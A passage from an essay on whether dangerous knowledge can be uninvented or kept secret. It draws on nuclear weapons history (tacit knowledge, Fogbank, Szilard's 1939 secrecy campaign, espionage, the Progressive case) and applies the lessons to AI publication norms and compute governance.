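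The American journalist Jonathan Schell brought the claim to a mass audience in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argued that the danger came from humanity's having learned a certain amount of physics, not from any particular missile or government, and that no treaty could reverse this, though he still wanted disarmament. A year later the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, six scholars including Joseph Nye and Samuel Huntington, started from the same claim in *Living with Nuclear Weapons* and concluded that people had to live with the weapons and manage the risk. They likened the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, in a passage that MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) quotes as the conventional wisdom: "The atomic fire cannot be extinguished." The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because billions of people light fires and teach their children to do it,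 while only specialists in a handful of countries have ever built nuclear warheads.

Politicians shortened the claim to a slogan. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990, often said that nuclear weapons could not be disinvented, and used the slogan to argue against Ronald Reagan's hope of abolishing them.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

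1. Discovered knowledge persists.
2. Whoever has the knowledge can build the thing.
3. Someone will want to build it.
4. Therefore control after discovery fails.

If all three premises are true, and whoever the third premise refers to has the knowledge, then somebody will build the technology. Whether that means control has failed depends on its goal. A government that wanted no nuclear weapons anywhere failed in 1945, but one that wanted fewer weapons, built later and in fewer hands, could succeed even if every premise were true.

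The phrase "cannot be recalled" also has three meanings, and the argument is persuasive largely because it switches between them. It can mean that people cannot forget what they have learned, cannot withhold it from others, or cannot leave it unused. Each claim depends on different evidence. Physicists everywhere remember how fission works, and nobody has withheld that knowledge from Germany or Japan. Both countries could almost certainly build a bomb, but neither has done so in eighty years.

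People who say "you can't disinvent the bomb" usually offer evidence for the first meaning, which is the easiest to believe, but the policy conclusion depends on the third. Accepting that textbooks will survive doesn't commit a listener to any view about what governments will choose to do with them.

### Tacit knowledge and uninvention

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) gives reason to doubt even the claim that discovered knowledge can't be forgotten. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on in words, equations, drawings or files, from tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and by working with others. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the standard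 example, since most riders can't explain how they stay upright and nobody learns from a manual.

Explicit knowledge survives as long as someone keeps the documents, but tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, argued that nuclear weapons depend on both kinds. If design and production stopped for long enough, say two generations, they argued, the remaining drawings would not be enough, and engineers would have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them. They called this uninvention. Their evidence came from the wartime work at Los Alamos, the testimony of weapons designers, and the history of other countries' programmes.

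Physicists badly underestimated the practical work at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once the plants had produced enough fissile material. Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan, from autumn 1942, allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from unforeseen engineering problems.

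MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, without asking for secret information. By the 1980s designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these had not made their knowledge explicit. They said that the programs left out some of the physics, that a prediction within 25% of a test's measured energy counted as pretty good, and that only experience taught them when to trust the output. One had tried to write a secret textbook of everything he knew and had given up. A new recruit needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. Two estimates put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty and about seventy.

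These witnesses had a stake in the answer. MacKenzie acknowledges that some of the testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and that an elite whose jobs are under threat may exaggerate how hard its members would be to replace. The designers had also spent their careers on compact, refined warheads with little margin for error. Cruder weapons allow more error, and people dispute how much judgement they require.

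The record of other countries is therefore the better test. MacKenzie's chronology shows that later programmes took longer than the first, though they should have been much quicker if written knowledge were enough.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
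| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

The Soviet Union and Britain are the most informative cases because both set out to copy an American bomb. Soviet designers had a detailed description and diagram from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for them. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and who wrote a manual from memory. They still took longer than the Americans to build a bomb. An early plan provided for fewer than 400 staff in the whole British atomic research establishment, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000.

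The dates don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, though, because much of the time went on building reactors and plants to make fissile material, and most of the later programmes had less money than the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie also notes that every other country that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s, when he was writing, seems to have succeeded at the first attempt. If local know-how mattered as much as the strongest version of the theory implies, some of those first tests should have failed. (North Korea's, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and many analysts regard it as at least a partial failure.) The failures in MacKenzie's account came at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two tests, in 1953, fizzled so badly that one left its tower standing. Livermore's staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but they were trying a new design,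 so their failure is weak evidence about how hard it is to copy an existing one.

Iraq is a case without that complication. In *Wasting Assets* (1997), an essay for the London Review of Books, MacKenzie describes a nuclear programme that had run for about a decade, employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and found Western companies willing to sell it equipment. Progress was slow because the staff could not learn quickly enough how to use what they had bought. MacKenzie reasons that if Saddam Hussein had thought in 1990 that a bomb was close, he would have waited for it before invading Kuwait.

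MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", and MacKenzie lists three qualifications. People would still know from the earlier programmes roughly how hard the task was, they could draw on related skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and there might be simpler routes to a crude bomb. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa had to some extent done. They have a good case that rebuilding a modern arsenal from documents would take years of relearning, but the case is much weaker for a single crude weapon, which is what many people fear most.

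### Los Alamos after testing, and Fogbank

The 1995 article suggested that the United States might lose knowledge even without disarming, because a ban on testing would cut designers off from the experience that had formed their judgement. The country has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has replied that weapons knowledge is spread across many trades, not concentrated in a few dozen designers, and that it changes more than it disappears. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, gives examples of this change. Weapons scientists now use modern physics to reinterpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had lain in filing cabinets, and they convert old two-dimensional simulations into three-dimensional ones that run on newer computers. The successors of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees learn a different craft,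 but the laboratories have continued to vouch for the warheads.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a test ban alone would bring about uninvention, but a weaker one to the main thesis, which concerned what would happen if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation. The American government instead spent billions of dollars a year to keep the laboratories working, which is evidence that the knowledge needs upkeep. Spreading knowledge over many trades doesn't always protect it either, since each trade can lose its part.

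The United States did lose some of the knowledge needed to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, used in several of its warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989 and then closed. Around 2000 the government needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Production problems cost an extra $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warheads by at least a year.

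According to an account that Los Alamos published the same year, engineers followed the old process as closely as they could and still got a faulty product. They eventually found that the result depended on an impurity in the original raw material, and that a modern cleaning step was removing it. The workers of the 1980s had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told anyone even if they had stayed. MacKenzie and Spinardi had described fragile knowledge held in people's skill and judgement, but in this case nobody had the knowledge, and the old process had worked partly by luck.

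Fogbank is the best single piece of evidence that documents and drawings may not be enough to restart production, even after a gap of only about a decade, far less than two generations. The engineers did solve the problem within about eight years, but they had money, samples of the original material and the rest of the weapons complex to help them. A country that had closed all of its laboratories would be missing many such details at once.

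### The Nth Country Experiment

A secret American experiment in the 1960s tested the second premise, that whoever has the knowledge can build the thing. Four countries had nuclear weapons by the spring of 1964, and officials wanted to know how many more could follow. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists, all recent PhDs with no weapons experience, to design a bomb that would give a small country real influence abroad. They could use only published sources. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing and sent it through an intermediary to experienced designers, who worked out what would have happened and sent back the answer.

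The physicists worked part-time for three years and submitted their design in 1967. Officials then sent them to lecture at government agencies without telling them whether the design was any good. A weapons designer finally told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Nautilus concludes that access to fissile material, not scientific know-how, limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The experiment supports the point about material, but it supports the point about know-how only for design. The team never built a bomb, made any plutonium or enriched uranium, or trained a workforce. They also worked in a wealthy country and had good libraries and a computer. Most importantly, the designers who answered their questions had the experience that the experiment was meant to do without. The designers may have given the team only test results, but a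 small country's physicists would have had to run the tests themselves, with equipment they first had to learn to use.

The experiment does point to one piece of knowledge that nobody can uninvent. Dave Dobson, one of the three, said their big advantage over the Manhattan Project scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. That fact can be stated in a sentence and passed on without any skill, and it would survive the loss of every drawing and every designer. People planning a new programme who know it don't have to wonder whether to begin. The first premise is most secure for knowledge that a thing is possible and least secure for knowledge of how to do it.

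*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article for a CIA journal, argues that a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind gained through experience, is unlikely to stop a country's secret bomb programme, but that the programme will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. Dennis cites press reports that China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two, and judges that the gift barely sped up Pakistan's own work. He also warns that the barrier can shrink as manufacturers build skills into machines. For example, laboratories now buy a machine to copy DNA in a test tube, a task that once depended on a technician with "golden hands".

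Countries that lack experience can also acquire it. After 1991, American officials feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states, and they paid many of them to stay at home. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) finds that the feared exodus never happened. Successful programmes almost never hired foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists to train in civilian laboratories abroad and then brought them back. Even so, they learned some things only by failing. Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, before they realised that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced them.

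So the second premise is true of a determined state with time and money, but not of anyone who has only the documents. While such a state is working through its mistakes, other countries can detect its programme, negotiate with its government or cut off its supplies. They can therefore still exercise control after discovery, by delaying the programme.

### South Africa and the unmaking of an arsenal

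The third premise, that someone will want to build the thing, is true of nuclear weapons if "someone" means at least one government, since nine have them. The record is against the stronger claim that people who use the argument often have in mind, that nearly every government able to build a weapon eventually will. In 1963 President Kennedy worried publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The technology has become easier to get since then, but the number is still well below his range.

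South Africa is the hardest case for the premise because its government had built nuclear weapons. MacKenzie dates the start of its weapons programme to 1971, and it had a usable bomb by 1979. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six bombs and had since dismantled them. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. Officials destroyed the design documents, and IAEA inspectors examined the sites and production records and found no sign that anything had been held back.

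South Africa still knew how to build the bombs, however. The engineers were alive, and the uranium from the bombs stayed in the country under IAEA safeguards. As Carrigan describes, the weapons programme had grown out of a civilian one whose senior staff had trained in Europe and the United States, including five laboratory heads who trained at the same American centre. The civilian work continued. South Africa could have rebuilt its bombs during the 1990s, probably faster than it had built them the first time, but more than thirty years later it has not done so.

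South Africa's reasons for disarming limit how far other governments might follow its example. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and South Africa wanted to escape its isolation. Many observers also believe that the white government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to the majority government that would replace it. The arsenal was small and secret, so no alliance depended on it and the public had not grown attached to it. None of this is true of the United States, Russia or China. South Africa's example shows only that a government can disarm and leave the knowledge unused once it no longer has reasons to want a bomb.

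Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers what it would take for an established nuclear power to disarm and stay disarmed. He observes that a nuclear arsenal lasts only if people keep funding it, modernising the factories, training recruits, refurbishing the warheads and maintaining political support. To disarm, a state must "unmake" this whole system, which he divides into materials, skills, institutions and the meanings that people attach to the weapons, such as national status or ultimate security. As the state loses these, each becomes harder to restore without the others.

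He doesn't claim that unmaking can ever be final. A disarmed state that made nuclear weapons its top priority, whatever the time and cost, could probably rebuild them. He therefore distinguishes total irreversibility, which nobody can guarantee, from adequate irreversibility, which means making a return harder and less likely. At a minimum, a disarming state dismantles its warheads but keeps all the parts. It can go further by giving up the factories, and further still by closing its nuclear power stations, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives members a right to civilian nuclear energy. At every stage, both its capacity and its intention to rebuild matter. South Africa kept much of its capacity and relied on a change of intention, backed by inspections.

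Ritchie admits that his account is speculative, since no established nuclear power has disarmed, and his detailed evidence comes from the shrinking of the American weapons complex after the Cold War. But he asks a better question than whether knowledge lasts for ever. Suppose that in a disarmed world there is a 1% chance each year that some state rebuilds. Over a century, the chance that it happens at least once is about 63%, and the people who say the bomb can't be disinvented look right. If inspections, lost skills and changed attitudes cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the figure for the century is under 10%. The textbooks are the same in both cases. (The percentages are only for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.)

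### Opposite policies from one premise

The claim that knowledge persists does not by itself settle what to do. People who accept it have used it to defend at least four different policies, each time adding a further assumption.

Thatcher and the Harvard group used this argument to support keeping nuclear weapons permanently. They assumed that the first country to cheat in a disarmed world would have all the others at its mercy, and concluded that it would be safer for several countries to stay armed and deter each other. Their case for deterrence rests on that assumption about how much a cheat would gain, since the lasting knowledge explains only why cheating would be possible.

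Schell denied that assumption and argued for abolition. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries scrap their weapons but stay ready to rebuild them. A cheat would gain little, because its victims could soon rearm too. Under this plan, known as weaponless deterrence, the knowledge that nobody can erase would keep the peace. Its weak point is the one that MacKenzie and Spinardi had found. In a 2010 paper that Foreign Policy in Focus discusses, Christopher Ford objected that a disarmed country might find relearning very hard. Some of the experts he interviewed doubted that a workforce with no experience of building or testing the existing American warheads could reproduce them quickly and reliably. Foreign Policy in Focus drew a hopeful conclusion from the same passage, that disarmament is more likely to last if nuclear skills decay.

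Opponents of nuclear weapons have argued both that the knowledge will last and that it won't, and the two positions call for different treaties. Schell's plan requires every former nuclear power to keep teams of designers on standby, while MacKenzie and Spinardi's requires those teams to retire without successors. A treaty that let skills decay in some countries but maintained them in others would be worse than either, because it would restore the advantage for cheaters that the Harvard group feared.

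Other people have taken the claim as a reason to race ahead. In January 1950 President Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. They said it could, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted about three years. Amodei's view that nobody can stop AI, or even slow it much, invites the same response from governments today. Racing is good advice only if the advantage of getting there first outweighs the danger of hurrying everyone else along.

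Joy concluded that if nobody can recall a discovery, people should stop before they make it. He took the claim more seriously than advocates of the other policies did, since he treated every dangerous discovery as a permanent mistake. His policy also requires scientists to foresee what their research will eventually produce. Oppenheimer said in his 1947 lecture that no scientist can hope to judge this, except that sound work will produce knowledge. Yet he tried to make such a judgment in October 1949, when a committee of scientists he chaired advised the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. At the time nobody knew how to make one work, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a practical design until early 1951, a year after Truman had rejected the committee's advice.

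## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept secret

Joy wanted scientists to stop before they made a dangerous discovery. A milder policy is to let them make it and keep the result from people who might misuse it. A small group of physicists tried this in 1939, before any government asked them to. They faced much the same choice as an AI researcher deciding whether to publish a method that could do harm.

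### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Nazi Germany to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work, suspected him of wanting money, and disliked secrecy on principle. By December 1938 Szilard had lost faith in the idea himself, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin.

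Szilard, by then living in America, heard the news in January 1939. If each fission released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible after all, and he wanted to keep that from Germany. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, whose answer was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi thought it was cautious to play down something unlikely, while Szilard thought it was cautious to prepare for it.

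Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, but only to say that a telegram might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later but did not mention secrecy. No telegram came, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie and two colleagues published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had observed the same thing on 3 March, using a gram of radium he had rented with a borrowed $2,000.

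The Columbia physicists had agreed to delay their papers because Fermi, who was outvoted, accepted the majority's decision. After the French paper appeared, Fermi saw nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction could work. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a detailed scheme to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it, as did a competing team in Washington.

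Joliot-Curie refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account from August 1945, gives one apparent reason, that a letter on the subject had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart found several reasons. The French had seen a press release that wrongly credited the Washington team with the French discovery. They believed in open science and needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement proposed, as far as they could tell, by two refugees without much standing. A bomb seemed many years away, since physicists then assumed that it would need tons of uranium.

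On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and Columbia published too. Szilard later complained that Columbia's decision rested on a misunderstanding. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and took this as proof of a leak, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

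Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because the plan left out the German and Soviet physicists, who could have done the experiment themselves. French agreement would probably have gained months, which might still have mattered with a war about to start.

### What the physicists withheld in 1940

American physicists went on publishing after war broke out in Europe, but Szilard gradually persuaded them to stop. He held back his own long paper on reactors and proposed paying young physicists who kept quiet, since scientists without a reputation lose the most by not publishing. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. It could therefore serve as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi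 lost his temper, but his department head sided with Szilard.

In the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. A committee he led let harmless papers through and circulated the others privately. The committee had no legal power, but within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission. France was collapsing, and people who had recently opposed any censorship changed their minds.

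Four results from 1940 show that publishing a finding was only loosely connected to whether others learned it. The table draws on Weart and on *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

| Result | What its authors did | What happened abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A uranium reactor should be possible | Szilard withheld his calculations | Heisenberg in Germany, a French team and several Soviet groups had the same idea |
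| Graphite absorbs few neutrons | Fermi and Anderson withheld the figure | German physicists measured it wrongly and gave up on graphite |
| A reactor would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb | Louis Turner of Princeton withheld his paper | German physicists had the idea within about two months, and Soviet physicists got it from spies in 1943 |
| Uranium can turn into neptunium, the step before plutonium | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published | Soviet physicists overlooked the paper until 1943 |

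Graphite is the strongest example in favor of Szilard's push for secrecy. German physicists turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it, so Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They would have been less likely to overlook a paper by Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize.

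Even with a correct figure, Germany would have needed a huge industrial effort to build a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that the armaments minister Albert Speer asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, and Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. A working reactor might have made both men more ambitious, though nobody can say how much.

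Katja Grace examined the episode in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether anyone had ever foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz sums up Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best. That is a fair judgement of the results, but a poor guide to whether Szilard was right to try, because in 1940 he couldn't know that the German project would stall, and withholding a few papers required very little sacrifice.

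### Flerov and the missing papers

Censorship also suggested that secret work was under way. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913"). Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which would have been remarkably quick, since Breit's committee only started work that summer. He doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to prevent the inference.

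Flerov's letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. According to Holloway, a spy had already sent Moscow a secret British report, in October 1941, concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

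Once the United States had used an atomic bomb, censorship could no longer hide the fact that such a bomb could work. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets, and knowing it later helped the Nth Country team.

Soviet specialists also learned from a smaller omission. The first edition of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet specialists compared the two editions line by line and realized from the cut that reactor poisoning was important.

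### Espionage and the length of a lead

Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its guards, censors and desert laboratory. Klaus Fuchs passed on secrets, and several other people inside the project did so independently of him. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, had about 3,000 pages of recent material to review. One later estimate put the total at 10,000 pages.

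The Americans didn't discover Fuchs's spying until 1949, three years after he left Los Alamos, when code-breakers found one of his reports among wartime Soviet messages, according to The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case*. A government or company that believes it is years ahead of its rivals may be relying on a secret they already have.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He applies this to a plan some people have suggested for AI, in which a leading project builds ever more powerful systems and leaves most of the safety work until just before they match human intelligence. If ideas leak as fast as they did from Los Alamos, rivals will be close behind, and the leader will have almost no time for that work. Ord concludes that research on safety and control has to proceed alongside the rest of development.

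Ord acknowledges an objection to his argument, which is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and it had unusual help from people who believed in communism. At Cambridge alone, perhaps 150 students belonged to communist cells. Ord replies that a belief in open technology might motivate leakers today, though he presents this as a guess.

A stronger objection is that the United States kept a four-year lead despite the spies. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme only one or two years. Much of the remaining delay came from a shortage of uranium, which Soviet officials did not know where to find in August 1945, and from having to build an industry that employed over 600,000 people by 1951.

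Ord's inference is therefore strongest where rivals already have the chips and staff to use an idea as soon as they hear of it, as several AI companies do. Thieves who copied a model's weights would gain even more than a rival who only heard an idea.

### What secrecy did to decisions

Secrecy also hindered the American programme's own research. In spring 1940 Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, planned a meeting about Szilard's and Fermi's research but at first did not want to invite either man, because the subject was secret. The next year he received the British report on the feasibility of a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. A physicist from the British programme flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Security checks also failed to exclude Fuchs, even though a Gestapo report had named him as a communist.

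President Roosevelt restricted discussion of nuclear policy to six people, including himself, and his science adviser told the physicists not to offer opinions on it. Ord calls this a large mistake because the scientists had thought much harder about the consequences than the politicians had. Harry Truman was first fully briefed on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president and less than four months before Hiroshima.

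According to Hatz, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue in their 2021 study of early plans for international control that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside an organisation and undermine the trust that cooperation between countries requires. The wartime alliance supports the point about trust. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, and Churchill refused. Moscow knew about the bomb anyway, and also knew that its allies were buying up the world's uranium. The refusal therefore kept very little secret and gave Stalin another reason for suspicion. It is much less certain that telling him would have prevented an arms race.

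### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

The Smyth Report was partly an attempt to settle what scientists could say after the war. They could safely discuss anything in it, but discussing anything it left out could lead to prosecution. Physicists could still work out some of what was missing. In autumn 1945 William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania did so in seminars that started from the report, without needing stolen documents. *Openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) reports that they had compiled the results for publication by early 1946. They wanted to protest against the restrictions on nuclear research.

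Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material is "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of it, and stays so until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Read literally, the Act applies even to a student who works out a bomb design alone, without having seen a classified document.

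The government tested this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the explanation together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He believed that secrecy kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In March, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication at the government's request, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

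The government dropped the case within six months. A researcher for the defence had found a report with sensitive details about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. Then in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied weapons as a hobby, that contained much of the information in Morland's article. The magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

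Officials had confirmed by suing that Morland's account was close to the truth, which no reader could otherwise have been sure of. They might have protected the secret better by ignoring him. But no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of his article, which suggests that the judge overestimated the danger of publishing a description of the principle.

### GPT-2 and the balance between attackers and defenders

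AI researchers had their own argument about secrecy in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months. The company had already published a paper on how the model worked, and by August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and released a copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the model delayed people with modest resources by roughly six months, and would have delayed a determined government by less.

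Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, outside researchers studied the smaller versions, and the company trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Critics complained that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention, and that they could not check its claims without the model. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is better evidence of how long a secret lasts than of whether this one was worth keeping.

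In a 2020 paper on the offence-defence balance of scientific knowledge, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed deciding whether to publish research by asking if publication would help attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain most when many people are looking for a solution, an effective one exists, and everyone at risk can easily adopt it.

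Software flaws often meet the conditions for defence. A researcher reports a flaw to the software's maker, the maker sends a repair to millions of computers, and then the researcher publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people debating AI had borrowed conclusions from this practice without checking that they fit. A software update can't fix people's tendency to believe convincing fakes. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew a tool for detecting newer models' output because it was too inaccurate, which supports the warning.

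By the same test, Szilard was right to want the graphite measurement kept secret. The likely attackers were excellent physicists who needed the figure, and publishing it would not have helped anyone defend a city.

### What AI companies publish and withhold in 2026

AI companies have become far more secretive since GPT-2. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of compute, and the training data and method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. Companies now profit from secrecy, so their arguments for it deserve some suspicion, as did Fermi and Joliot-Curie's arguments for openness in 1939, when both had a personal interest in publishing.

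The leading American developers still withhold most of this for their strongest models in 2026. They publish safety research, and they usually release a new model with a system card, a long document describing their tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of leading models along with much of the method.

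In at least one important case, keeping methods secret delayed competitors only briefly. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but withheld the details and the model's full reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released a model with similar scores and explained how it was trained. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. Even without any copying, every competitor could learn from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked.

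A delay of a few months can still be valuable if somebody uses it, for instance to repair software that a new model can break into. But secrecy also means that fewer people can catch mistakes, which can be serious. During the war, British and German physicists both measured graphite wrongly. The Americans eventually told the British, but the Germans had no foreign colleagues to correct them and never found the error. A company that tests its own models in private runs a similar risk. Breit's committee reduced this risk by circulating sensitive papers among physicists it trusted, and AI companies can similarly give outside testers confidential access to a model before its release.

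## Uranium, computer chips and copied models

If secret ideas leak within a couple of years, a government that wants to slow the spread of a technology has to control something else. With nuclear weapons, it could control fissile material, which is scarce and countable, and which the Nth Country team would still have needed after designing its bomb. Supporters of compute controls expect ideas about AI to spread too, so they propose controlling the advanced chips that developers need to train a powerful model.

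*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this approach. Its nineteen authors, several of them then at OpenAI, argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than AI's other inputs. Outsiders can detect it, since a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Its owner can exclude other users by disconnecting them. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can supply them. When the paper appeared, TSMC of Taiwan made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produced. Nuclear equipment has more suppliers. The goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, watches for possible weapons use have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

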